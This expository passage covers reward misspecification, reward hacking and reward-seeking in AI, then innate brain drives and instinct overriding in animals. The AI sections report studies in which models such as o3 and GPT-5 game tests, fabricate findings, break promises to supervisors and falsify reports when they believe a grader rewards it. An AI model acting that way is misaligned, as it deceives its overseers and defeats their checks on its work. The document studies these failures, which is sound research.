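Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that optimising an incomplete objective can make people worse off than if the machine had done nothing. In their model, people want more of every attribute that describes the world, and these attributes compete for limited resources. The machine's objective counts only some of them.

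Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention, which the model represents as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only A + B. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

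| A and B, each | C and D, each | System's score (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

*One path that the recommender could take as it raises its score.*

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps at first because revenue and engagement were too low. After the second row, each increase in the score loses more utility through lower diversity and well-being than it adds. The last step raises the score by about 0.1 and lowers true utility by almost 2. Designers who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

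The general theorem covers any fixed objective that rises with the attributes it counts and omits at least one other. If the machine optimises this objective fully, true utility eventually falls below any level you care to name. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- Having more of any attribute uses up some of the shared resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the possible worlds with at least a given utility form a compact set.)
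- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The machine keeps going until its score approaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

The proof starts with any level of utility and all the possible worlds at least that good. By the second assumption, one of these worlds gives the machine the highest score in the group. From there, the machine can slightly reduce an attribute its score omits and use the freed resources to increase one the score includes. Its score is now higher than in any world in the group, so the new world must be worse than the chosen level. A machine that optimises fully will eventually pass the group's highest score.

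In the table, utility stops falling at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can become extremely bad, and some real attributes can't. The theorem also requires full optimisation, and a machine that stopped at the second row would have done only good. But the proof applies to any optimisation method, so a cleverer one offers no protection and, if anything, reaches the bottom row sooner.

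Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their current levels, which turns the missing part of the objective into a hard constraint. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but the constraint can rule out improvements. If diversity and well-being must stay at 6.4 in the example, the system can't improve at all and never reaches the second row. The designers also need a way to protect attributes they haven't listed.

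The other remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it includes whatever people currently care about most. This provably helps if the machine wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly between updates. However, the objective is then no longer fixed, and people must keep the ability to change it.

### Do more capable planners exploit more?

The theorem compares more optimisation with less only in theory. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured real agents, which they trained on nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true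 one.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars near a motorway slip road. The true goal was to shorten everyone's journey, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones learned to stop a car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving quickly but blocked the cars behind the stopped one. This raised the average speed but also lengthened journey times. Pan and colleagues found that such changes could appear abruptly as capability increased, so a designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning.

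Recent language models also exploit faulty tests, but the rate depends heavily on the task. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 percent at another. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one group of these tasks. Stronger models generally cheated more, but hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero.

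The problem continued in 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found the highest cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Hu and colleagues also write that reward hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved.

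There is also evidence that stronger models can game rules less. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that, on average, Opus 4 wrote code merely to fit the tests 67 percent less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier and weaker model. So a developer can make a model more capable while reducing at least the kinds of gaming it measures.

A better reward can have a large effect even when the model stays the same. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how alarming its findings were, then for identifying a behaviour they had planted. It gamed both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations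 of the same model and reward the better one. For half of the training, they also used models with nothing planted, so that false alarms would not be rewarded.

This version held up much better. Its audit quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 out of 100. Training exposed no serious gap in the new reward, though gaps may still exist.

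These results suggest that a more capable planner is better at finding gaps, but how often it exploits them also depends on whether it can reach them and whether training has rewarded exploiting them. A fixed reward written for a weak planner may therefore need review before a stronger one trains on it.

### When the planner models its grader

The *CoastRunners* agent had no concept of a reward function and simply repeated actions that had earned points. A language model can instead work out what its *grader*, the program that scores its answers in training, is likely to check. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that it differs from reward hacking. The boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A language model might be able to pass a programming test by writing the expected answers directly into its code. If it solves the problem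 properly because it reasons that a grader would catch the trick, it is seeking reward but not hacking. It is doing both if it uses the trick because it reasons that the trick would work.

A model that behaves well to satisfy its grader earns the same reward as one that does what its users want, so training can't select for the second. A low rate of observed hacking could come from either model. The two would behave differently if they concluded that the grader was absent or easy to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues devised a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

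They took four versions of o3 from different points in a single training run that included no safety training. For each comparison they made two copies of a version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and the users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that served its users would follow the users' style both times, but a reward-seeker would switch with the grader. The measure was, in its simplest form,

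gap = R(grader prefers the style, users don't) − R(users prefer the style, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model used that style. A positive gap means that it sided with the grader. Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that the gaps were comparable for common and rare styles.

Across 14 programming tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The gaps in how much they sided with each of those other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to invented documents. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

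Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9 percent of the time when these preferences were swapped. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

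These figures come from unfinished versions of o3 without safety training, not from the released model. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce reward-seeking, although a test of one open model is not enough to tell which difference in training mattered.

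Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Learning to exploit particular tests had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general.

### Why a habit spreads when nobody rewards it

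A reward function scores results, but training changes whatever habits produced them. Evolutionary biologists use the *Price equation* to describe a similar process. For a trait that passes on unchanged, it reads

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z measures the trait, w is how successfully each individual reproduces, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to do better.

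Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of its attempts. These attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, and the others 40 percent. If each round of training makes both kinds of attempt more or less common in proportion to their success, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to 27 percent after one round, 36 percent after two and about 94 percent after ten. The reward function only ever checked whether the attempt succeeded. (Real training updates are more complicated, but they also strengthen whatever goes along with success.)

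*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment on a simple policy small enough for exact calculation. The reward depended on the quality of the policy's actions, and the researchers varied the correlation between that quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The reward function was the same each time, so reading it alone would not have shown whether the trait would become more or less common.

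Varied training may favour reward-seeking over narrower tricks. Suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced in at most 100 rounds, whereas working out what the grader wants might be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the limit for each narrow trick falls to 10 rounds. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

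Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. If task variety does favour reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests, adding training tasks to close gaps can eliminate narrow tricks like the boat's but may also strengthen the habit of looking for whatever the next grader rewards.

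### An outweighed penalty, a wrong model and a harmful permitted route

Rule failures with different causes need different remedies, but people often describe them all as the planner "getting around" the rule. Suppose a hospital delivery robot must stay below walking pace within two metres of a person.

If the robot loses 10 points for speeding past people and 15 for a late delivery, it will speed whenever that lets it arrive on time. The penalty works as designed but is too small to outweigh the loss from being late. A larger penalty would help, and a gate that limited the robot's speed would help more. Penalties do sometimes work. In the robot-car experiments by Oh and colleagues, the unfiltered learner lost all further reward after a violation, and it had fewer violations as it learned.

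Suppose a gate limits the robot's speed, but its camera fails to recognise a patient lying on a trolley. The gate's model of the situation is wrong, so it lets the robot pass at full speed. A larger penalty would not help, because the gate registers no violation. The remedy is a better camera or a wider safety margin. The learned filter that Oh and colleagues tested let some violations through for a similar reason.

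Finally, suppose that the camera and gate work perfectly, and the robot waits between deliveries in front of a fire exit because that spot is closest to the lift. It has always obeyed the rule, but the *permitted route is harmful*. A better camera would not help, because the hospital's rule doesn't mention exits. The same is true of the car that stopped on the slip road, since a filter that prevented every collision would still have allowed it to stop there.

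The robot's records would show the outweighed penalty, because they would list each violation and its penalty. They would show nothing wrong in the other two cases. Someone would have to watch the corridor to discover that the robot had passed a patient too fast or was blocking an exit. A better planner is also most likely to make matters worse in these two cases, because it can find more ways to exploit what the rule or the camera misses. A hospital that judged whether its rule still worked by counting violations would miss both problems.

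### Putting a filter on a policy that trained without one

Even a filter with a correct model and a sensible rule can produce poor results if the planner trained without it. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid, then placed obstacles across its usual route. The agent followed the old route and hit an obstacle. They then added a shield, a filter that replaced every unsafe move with "stop". The agent no longer collided, but it never reached its goal because it kept proposing the same blocked move.

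Jin and colleagues' own shield temporarily adjusts the planner's value estimates by simulating what the planner and the shield will do over the next few steps. Without this lookahead, the agent was still looping after 30 steps. With one step of lookahead, it got past the obstacles and took about 6 percent more steps than the shortest path, averaged over several starting points. Looking two steps ahead reduced the excess to about 5 percent, but each move took 50 percent longer to compute. Occasional random safe moves also helped the agent escape loops.

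In a second grid, a gate on the agent's usual route stayed closed until the third step. The simple shield made the agent wait in front of the gate and then let it through, which happened to be the fastest solution. An agent that Jin and colleagues retrained with the gate in place took a detour and needed 13 steps. But if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the detour would have been better, and the agent with the simple shield would still have waited.

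Repeated overrides can also make a filter less safe. Suppose a filter fails at random, once in every 100,000 interventions. If the planner needs one intervention per hour, the filter will fail about once in 11 years. If the planner pushes against the limit every second, the filter will fail about once every 28 hours. Training with the filter on can therefore improve safety as well as performance, provided the planner learns to propose actions that need no correction.

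## How do innate drives steer a brain that learns?

An animal's fixed brain circuits are active while the rest of its brain learns, so no filter has to be added after training. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a detailed account of how these circuits guide learning, based on his synthesis of other people's experiments. Even the Asterisk article that argues for the account's importance calls it far from validated in its details.

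### A brain in two parts

In the *Two Subsystems* chapter of the online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that *learn from scratch* and parts that do not. A part that learns from scratch is useless to the animal until experience has shaped it, like an artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths. He puts more than 90 percent of the human brain in this group, which he calls the *Learning Subsystem*. It includes the cortex, which handles language and planning, and the hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*.

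The Steering Subsystem produces some behaviour directly. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a swooping bird, and connects straight to a circuit for running away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably be killed the first time it failed to run.

The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards and other teaching signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes suggests, as a simplification, that squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, but that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a human brainstem rewards high social status. Similarly, the same learning program can master chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

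Learning from scratch does not mean starting as a blank slate. In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, Byrnes says that the genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns, but not what each region will have learned by adulthood.

### Why a fixed circuit cannot recognise a debt

The Steering Subsystem has its own senses. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, detects simple patterns of shape and motion, and a cluster of cells lower in the brainstem responds to taste. *Limbic-Brainstem Roles in Perception, Cognition, Emotion and Behavior* describes such routes as rapid and coarse. They can detect sugar on the tongue, but not something abstract like a debt.

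A letter from the bank about a debt can make a person's heart race, yet the genome cannot specify a connection from the neurons that encode "debt" to a circuit for fear. This is because people learn the concept, and the cortical neurons that encode it differ from person to person. Someone who grows up without money or lending may never form the concept.

Byrnes calls this the *interface problem*. It is a version of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. A formal shield avoids it because an engineer defines "distance" and "speed" in advance and uses those terms both to write the rule and to describe the state. Evolution could not do this for concepts that each brain invents for itself.

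### A scorecard for every thought

Byrnes's solution is a large set of small learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one predicts a single Steering Subsystem signal, such as salivation, goosebumps or crying. One of them predicts *valence*, which is roughly how good or bad the current thought is overall. Together their outputs form a scorecard, and the process runs as follows:

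1. The planner settles on a thought, such as "I'll open the bank's letter".
2. Each predictor receives signals from the neurons active in that thought and predicts its own Steering Subsystem signal. The scorecard might read: racing heart 0.7, tears 0.1, sweet taste 0, valence −0.4.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, then sets the body's reactions and the actual valence.
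4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is strongly negative, the planner drops the thought and produces another.
5. The Steering Subsystem's signals train the predictors to do better next time.

In the simplest form of such training, each input to a predictor has a weight, which changes by

change in weight = learning rate × input × (actual signal − prediction)

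Suppose the heart predictor outputs 0.2 while someone reads about a debt, but the actual signal is 0.8. The weights from the active neurons rise, including those from the "debt" neurons, wherever they are. Inactive neurons have an input of zero, so their weights don't change. The genome only has to specify the signals and the learning rule, and experience determines which thoughts produce which scores.

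Step 4 resembles a gate that acts on plans before they become actions, but it gets most of its information about a plan from learned predictors. According to Byrnes, the Steering Subsystem usually adopts the predicted valence and replaces it only when it has its own evidence. For example, a person going upstairs for a warm sweater keeps climbing because of a learned prediction, and the fixed circuits get direct evidence only when the sweater is on.

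The planner cannot directly set its own scores, because only the Steering Subsystem's signals train the predictors. Byrnes sees this as a defence against the brain rewarding itself for doing nothing. The defence is incomplete because people can choose what to think about, and imagining kittens shivering in the rain can make them cry.

### The spider behind the wardrobe

*Reward Function Design* uses a spider to explain why the fixed circuits need these predictors. Suppose a large spider runs across a bedroom wall. A brainstem detector responds to its shape and movement and triggers alarm and a negative reward. The detector is crude, so it may also react to a centipede and miss a venomous spider that sits still. The spider then runs behind the wardrobe, where it is just as dangerous but the detector can no longer detect it.

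Suppose seeing a spider brings a reward of −10. The thought "there's a spider behind the wardrobe" shares many concepts with that sight, so its learned value might start at −6. If rewards came only from the detector, the thought would bring a reward of zero while the spider was hidden. If its value moved 30 percent of the way towards the latest reward each time, it would go from −6 to −4.2, then to −2.9, and after the fifth time it would be about −1. The person would learn that hidden spiders are harmless, and that closing their eyes is a good way to deal with a visible one.

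In Byrnes's account, the generalisation happens before the reward. While the spider is visible, a predictor learns that activity in the "spider" neurons goes with alarm. Those neurons are active again when the spider is behind the wardrobe, so the predictor signals alarm. The Steering Subsystem receives no evidence against this and issues a real negative reward, for example −6. The value of the thought of the spider stays at −6 because the reward keeps matching it. Byrnes notes in a discussion of *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* that seeing a spider generally causes a stronger reaction than expecting to see one.

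The predictor doesn't unlearn its alarm in the same way, because when the Steering Subsystem adopts a prediction, that prediction becomes the signal that trains the predictor, so the error is zero. Learning resumes when the Steering Subsystem overrides the prediction, for example after a long alarm in which nothing has happened. Byrnes speculates that this may be why staying in a frightening situation can cure a fear. The psychiatrist David Burns recalls standing terrified at the top of a ladder as a schoolboy until, after about 15 minutes, the fear suddenly disappeared for good.

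The predictor also has to link the alarm to the right thought. If the person was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared, the predictor could link the alarm to the singer. *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* proposes that a reflex prevents this by turning the person's eyes and attention to the spider. The predictor then learns from thoughts about the spider, and learns little or nothing while the person is only imagining or remembering.

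### From spiders to friends

Byrnes builds compassion out of similar parts. Brainstem detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of another person", and learned predictors extend this signal to people who are absent. Another predictor has learned from the person's own experience which neurons are active during displeasure. The thought "Zoe looks miserable" activates some of the same neurons. Because the other-person signal is on, the Steering Subsystem responds to this as Zoe's displeasure. A further variable records whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy. Roughly,

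reward = friendship × apparent pleasure × importance

where friendship is negative for an enemy and apparent pleasure is negative for someone who is suffering. A friend's suffering therefore feels bad and an enemy's feels good, so the same circuit could produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes says he is very confident about the detectors and predictors, but calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

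The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit. He claimed that a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will respond to other people's pain because that pain resembles its own. *Against Empathy-by-Default* replies that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. By the logic of the hidden spider example, the resemblance would stop mattering once the brain had learned that other people's injuries do not cause it pain.

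Byrnes also claims more broadly that every human motive, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. One argument in *New Version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* is that a game-playing program such as MuZero would act at random forever, and never begin to pursue justice, if its reward were always zero. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression.

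The MuZero argument shows that a learner needs some reward, but not that justice needs its own circuit. A few general drives, such as a desire for approval, might lead people to value justice. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus made patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. Stimulating fixed circuits can therefore produce such feelings, although ordinary shame might still begin elsewhere.

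### Counting kinds of cells

If the Steering Subsystem contains many separate innate rules, it should also need many specialised parts. In 2023, several research groups published atlases of the mouse brain that sorted its cells by which genes were active. They found thousands of cell types, with the greatest variety in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and nearby deep regions. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types.

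Chen and Macosko express the difference as a power law:

number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵏ

They find that k is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. If k were 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types, and if k were 1.2, it would have about 250 times as many. They explain this by comparing the cortex to a model that gains capacity by repeating the same units, and the Steering Subsystem to tax software, where each special case needs its own code. Swallowing alone involves dozens of muscles that have to work in sequence without letting food into the airway.

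The cell counts are strong evidence, but their interpretation is not independent of Byrnes, whom Chen and Macosko thank for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. The counts also cannot show that the cortex learns from scratch, because identical parts can have innate connections, just as a chip made of identical transistors can run a fixed program. They do show that this substrate is much more complex than a lorry's speed limiter. It is small and fixed compared with everything a person learns, but it contains very many separate rules.

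### Chicks, babies and childhood companions

Newly hatched chicks follow the first conspicuous moving object they see and soon prefer it to others, a process called *filial imprinting*. The object is usually their mother but can be a red box. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues at Cambridge found that chicks also have a preference before they have seen anything to imprint on. Chicks raised in the dark came to favour a stuffed hen over a box. This preference seemed to depend on the head and neck, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted the chicks about as well as a hen did. The innate template is therefore crude, but in a farmyard it is enough to direct the chick to its mother, whom it then learns to recognise.

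Horn and Brian McCabe also damaged a region of the chick's pallium, the bird equivalent of the cortex. The damage impaired the learned preference for a box but not the preference for a hen. Byrnes's account predicts this result if the template is in the Steering Subsystem.

A newer experiment by Justin Wood and colleagues is harder to interpret. They raised chicks in a virtual world containing one object, on which the chicks imprinted. For four days, four of the chicks saw the object go behind one screen and reappear behind another, thousands of times. In a later test, all four still spent more time near the screen the object had gone behind, as did the four chicks raised in a normal virtual world. In *Woods' New Preprint on Object Permanence*, Byrnes suspects the cause is a fixed brainstem rule that tracks where important things were last seen. He accepts that the result could also come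 from a strong bias in the learning regions, or from learning inside the egg, where spontaneous waves of activity in the retina may train the visual system.

Human babies also seem to have a crude template. In 1991, Johnson and colleagues moved patterns in front of babies less than an hour old, who turned further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. This preference faded in the second month. Johnson and John Morton proposed that a mechanism below the cortex directs newborns towards faces, and that the cortex learns from what they look at and later takes over. Other researchers found that newborns also prefer non-face patterns with more elements in the upper half, so the template may be even less specific than a face.

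Evidence from newborns is easy to misread. Researchers have argued for decades over whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music make them stick out their tongues too. Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded cortical responses to face-like patterns in babies one to four days old. These responses count against the claim that the cortex is useless at birth, unless the babies had already learned something about faces.

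The *Westermarck effect* may be a fixed rule that lowers a drive. In 1891, Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live together in early childhood do not become sexually attracted to each other. Sharing a childhood home is a crude sign of being siblings, so the rule should misfire when unrelated children grow up together. On Israeli kibbutzim, children lived in small mixed groups. Joseph Shepher (1971) examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years.

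That number means little without an estimate of how many to expect. If each person had four groupmates of the opposite sex and chose at random from 1,000 possible partners, there would be about 11 such marriages. People tend to marry people they know, which would raise the expected number, but kibbutz members also met many others during military service. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 people from kibbutzim, many recalled being attracted to members of their group, and few recalled any aversion.

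The evidence from Taiwan is stronger. Some families there adopted a young girl and raised her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had about 30 percent fewer children than couples who met as adults, and divorced more often. Critics point out that families often treated adopted girls badly and forced the marriages on both partners. But the effect was strongest when the girl arrived before about age three, which mistreatment alone does not easily explain.

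### Where the division blurs

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject Byrnes's division, as he acknowledges, because they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised abilities. He replies that the cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm everywhere, so its regions differ mainly in what they have learned. But cortical regions have between three and more than six layers and differ in their cells and connections. Byrnes compares these differences to different settings of a single program. His hypothesis could be true even if the cortex isn't uniform, because thousands of different algorithms could all learn from scratch. This also makes it harder to disprove. If innate wiring makes the cortex almost certain to learn a particular thing, it may not matter much whether that thing counts as learned.

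Experience also changes the Steering Subsystem, the supposedly fixed part of the brain. *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* describes a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes mice more aggressive after repeated wins, and one in rats that increases their appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Byrnes compares these changes to a counter in a computer program, which stores a number without learning a model of the world. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that experience can change some of the Steering Subsystem's settings even though its rules are fixed.

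The cortex can also influence the Steering Subsystem without going through a scorecard. Zhao and colleagues (2014) found that switching off a mouse's visual cortex weakened the superior colliculus's response to an approaching shape, although the cells remained just as selective for it. Mice can also learn to ignore such a shape. Learned parts of the brain can therefore change how strongly a fixed circuit responds without changing what it responds to.

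### What the account predicts

If the cortex learns from scratch, removing it should spare any useful behaviour that an animal has not had time to learn. Theories of innate cortical abilities predict that some of this behaviour would disappear. Rats without a cortex can still swim to a platform they can see, but they fail when they must work out its position from distant landmarks. This fits Byrnes's account, though it does not rule out innate cortical abilities that the task did not require.

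The scorecard makes a more distinctive prediction, because it keeps "salt is coming" separate from "this is bad". *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* discusses two relevant findings. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it before tasting any salt in their new state. But in other experiments, rats that had learned to press a lever for food did not adjust their effort to a change in hunger until they had eaten that food in the new state.

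A brain with only one learned value per situation should have kept avoiding the salt lever. A planner that could check any imagined future against its current needs should have adjusted in both cases. Byrnes proposes that the taste predictors work only a few seconds ahead, so they can reverse a reaction to salt that is about to arrive, while longer plans depend on the learned valence. His explanation fits both results, but he developed it after they were known.

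Byrnes's account also implies that damage to the predictors should remove the fear of a hidden spider but leave some alarm at a visible one. A patient known as S.M. does not fit this prediction neatly. Disease had destroyed her amygdala, where Byrnes places some of these predictors. She had said that she hated snakes and spiders, but when Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake and asked to touch a tarantula. This may be because the amygdala also helps to produce the alarm itself, or because the human spider detector is weak. A cleaner test would silence particular predictors in an animal and compare its reactions to a threat it can see with its reactions to one it only expects.

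## When are instincts overridden or fooled, and when do they hold?

### How mice learn to ignore a looming shadow

Mice instinctively flee from a dark shape expanding overhead, but they can learn not to. In *Overwriting an instinct* (2025), Mederos, Blakely and colleagues traced where in the brain this learning happens. They placed each mouse in a long arena with a shelter at one end and showed it an expanding dark disc overhead. Untrained mice consistently ran for the shelter. Mice that could reach it often continued to flee each time the disc appeared, through many repetitions over several sessions, perhaps because a mouse in a shelter has little chance to learn that the disc is harmless.

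The researchers blocked the way to the shelter with a barrier and showed the disc repeatedly, faint at first and then darker. They then removed the barrier and showed the disc 6 to 10 times at full contrast, and the trained mice rarely ran.

Mederos and colleagues found that mice needed several visual areas of the cortex to learn to ignore the disc, but not to keep ignoring it once they had learned. Untrained mice still fled when the researchers switched these areas off. Mice whose visual areas were off during training kept fleeing, while those whose visual areas were switched off only after training continued to ignore the disc.

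The lasting change was in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small region beneath the cortex. It receives signals from the eye and can inhibit the superior colliculus, which drives the escape. When the researchers switched off the vLGN in trained mice, the mice started fleeing from the disc again, and they went back to ignoring it as soon as the vLGN was back on.

Some cells in the vLGN suppress escape, but before training other cells inhibit them. During training, as the mouse learns that the disc is harmless, signals from the visual cortex help trigger the release of endocannabinoids, the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, which lastingly weaken this inhibition. The escape-suppressing cells then respond more strongly to the disc, and the mouse stays where it is. Drugs that blocked endocannabinoid signalling in the vLGN during training prevented the learning. Activating the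 escape-suppressing cells directly stopped even untrained mice from fleeing.

Most groups contained only 6 to 15 mice, but several methods produced the same result. Switching off the whole vLGN might make mice more fearful, so the researchers also destroyed only the cells that receive signals from the relevant visual areas, and those mice learned less well. Alexander Heimel, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said in The Transmitter's article *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses* that the location of the change greatly surprised him. Researchers usually associate fear memories with regions such as the hippocampus and amygdala.

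Learning may also suppress only part of an instinct. Williams, Snively and colleagues (2025), in *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*, showed looming discs to 31 mice on three consecutive days and left the shelter open. By the third day the mice froze less and came out of the shelter sooner, but they ran just as fast and reached the shelter just as quickly.

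### Holding an instinct down without erasing it

Despite its title, *Overwriting an instinct* describes an instinct that is suppressed but remains intact. Switching off the vLGN brought the escape back, which could not have happened if training had erased the escape circuit.

The cortex seems to play a more lasting role when mice learn to approach a smell they innately avoid. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior*, Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues (2024) gave thirsty mice a choice of two water spouts. One smelled of TMT, a component of fox droppings that mice avoid, and the other of a chemical that attracts them. When both spouts gave equal amounts of water, the mice spent more time at the attractive smell. The researchers then cut the water at the attractive spout to a tenth of the amount at the TMT spout, and swapped the smells every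 day so that the mice could not rely on location.

After three days, about half the mice spent at least one and a half times as long at the fox smell (TMT) as at the other. After six days, 83 percent did. The preference persisted in short tests without water. Another group smelled TMT for five days without a reward and avoided it no less, so the trained mice had not simply got used to the smell.

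Miyamoto and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals update what a cue is worth. The trained mice moved back towards their innate preference. This happened with two silencing methods, though each group had only five to eight mice. The mice could still tell two neutral smells apart and lick for water at the right one.

The orbitofrontal cortex may have been suppressing the aversion, or it may have been signalling that this spout usually gave more water, which gave the mice a reason to put up with the smell. When they smelled TMT, trained mice had less activity than untrained ones in several regions linked to fear and avoidance, which favours suppression. But that comparison used four mice per group and did not establish that the orbitofrontal cortex caused the difference.

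In both experiments the innate response returned when researchers disabled a particular part of the brain. To override the response, the shadow-trained mice relied on a stored change beneath the cortex, while the odour-trained mice still needed the cortex. An override that needs the cortex could fail whenever the cortex is damaged or otherwise impaired.

A newborn grips a finger placed in its palm. This reflex normally disappears during the first year as the brain matures, but it can return decades later if the frontal lobes are damaged. The circuit for gripping must therefore have remained after the reflex disappeared.

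### Breathing can be delayed but rarely refused

Some drives are much harder to override. People can stop breathing at will, but *Breath-holding and its breakpoint* (Parkes, 2005) found few reliable reports of anyone on dry land holding their breath until they passed out. An involuntary breath normally ends the attempt first.

People holding their breath start breathing again well before they would lose consciousness. In one experiment that Parkes cites, people took a full breath of air and held it as long as they could. The pressure of oxygen in their lungs fell from about 100 to 62 mmHg, and the pressure of carbon dioxide rose from about 40 to 54 mmHg. People typically lose consciousness when oxygen in the blood falls below about 27 mmHg or carbon dioxide reaches 90 to 120 mmHg.

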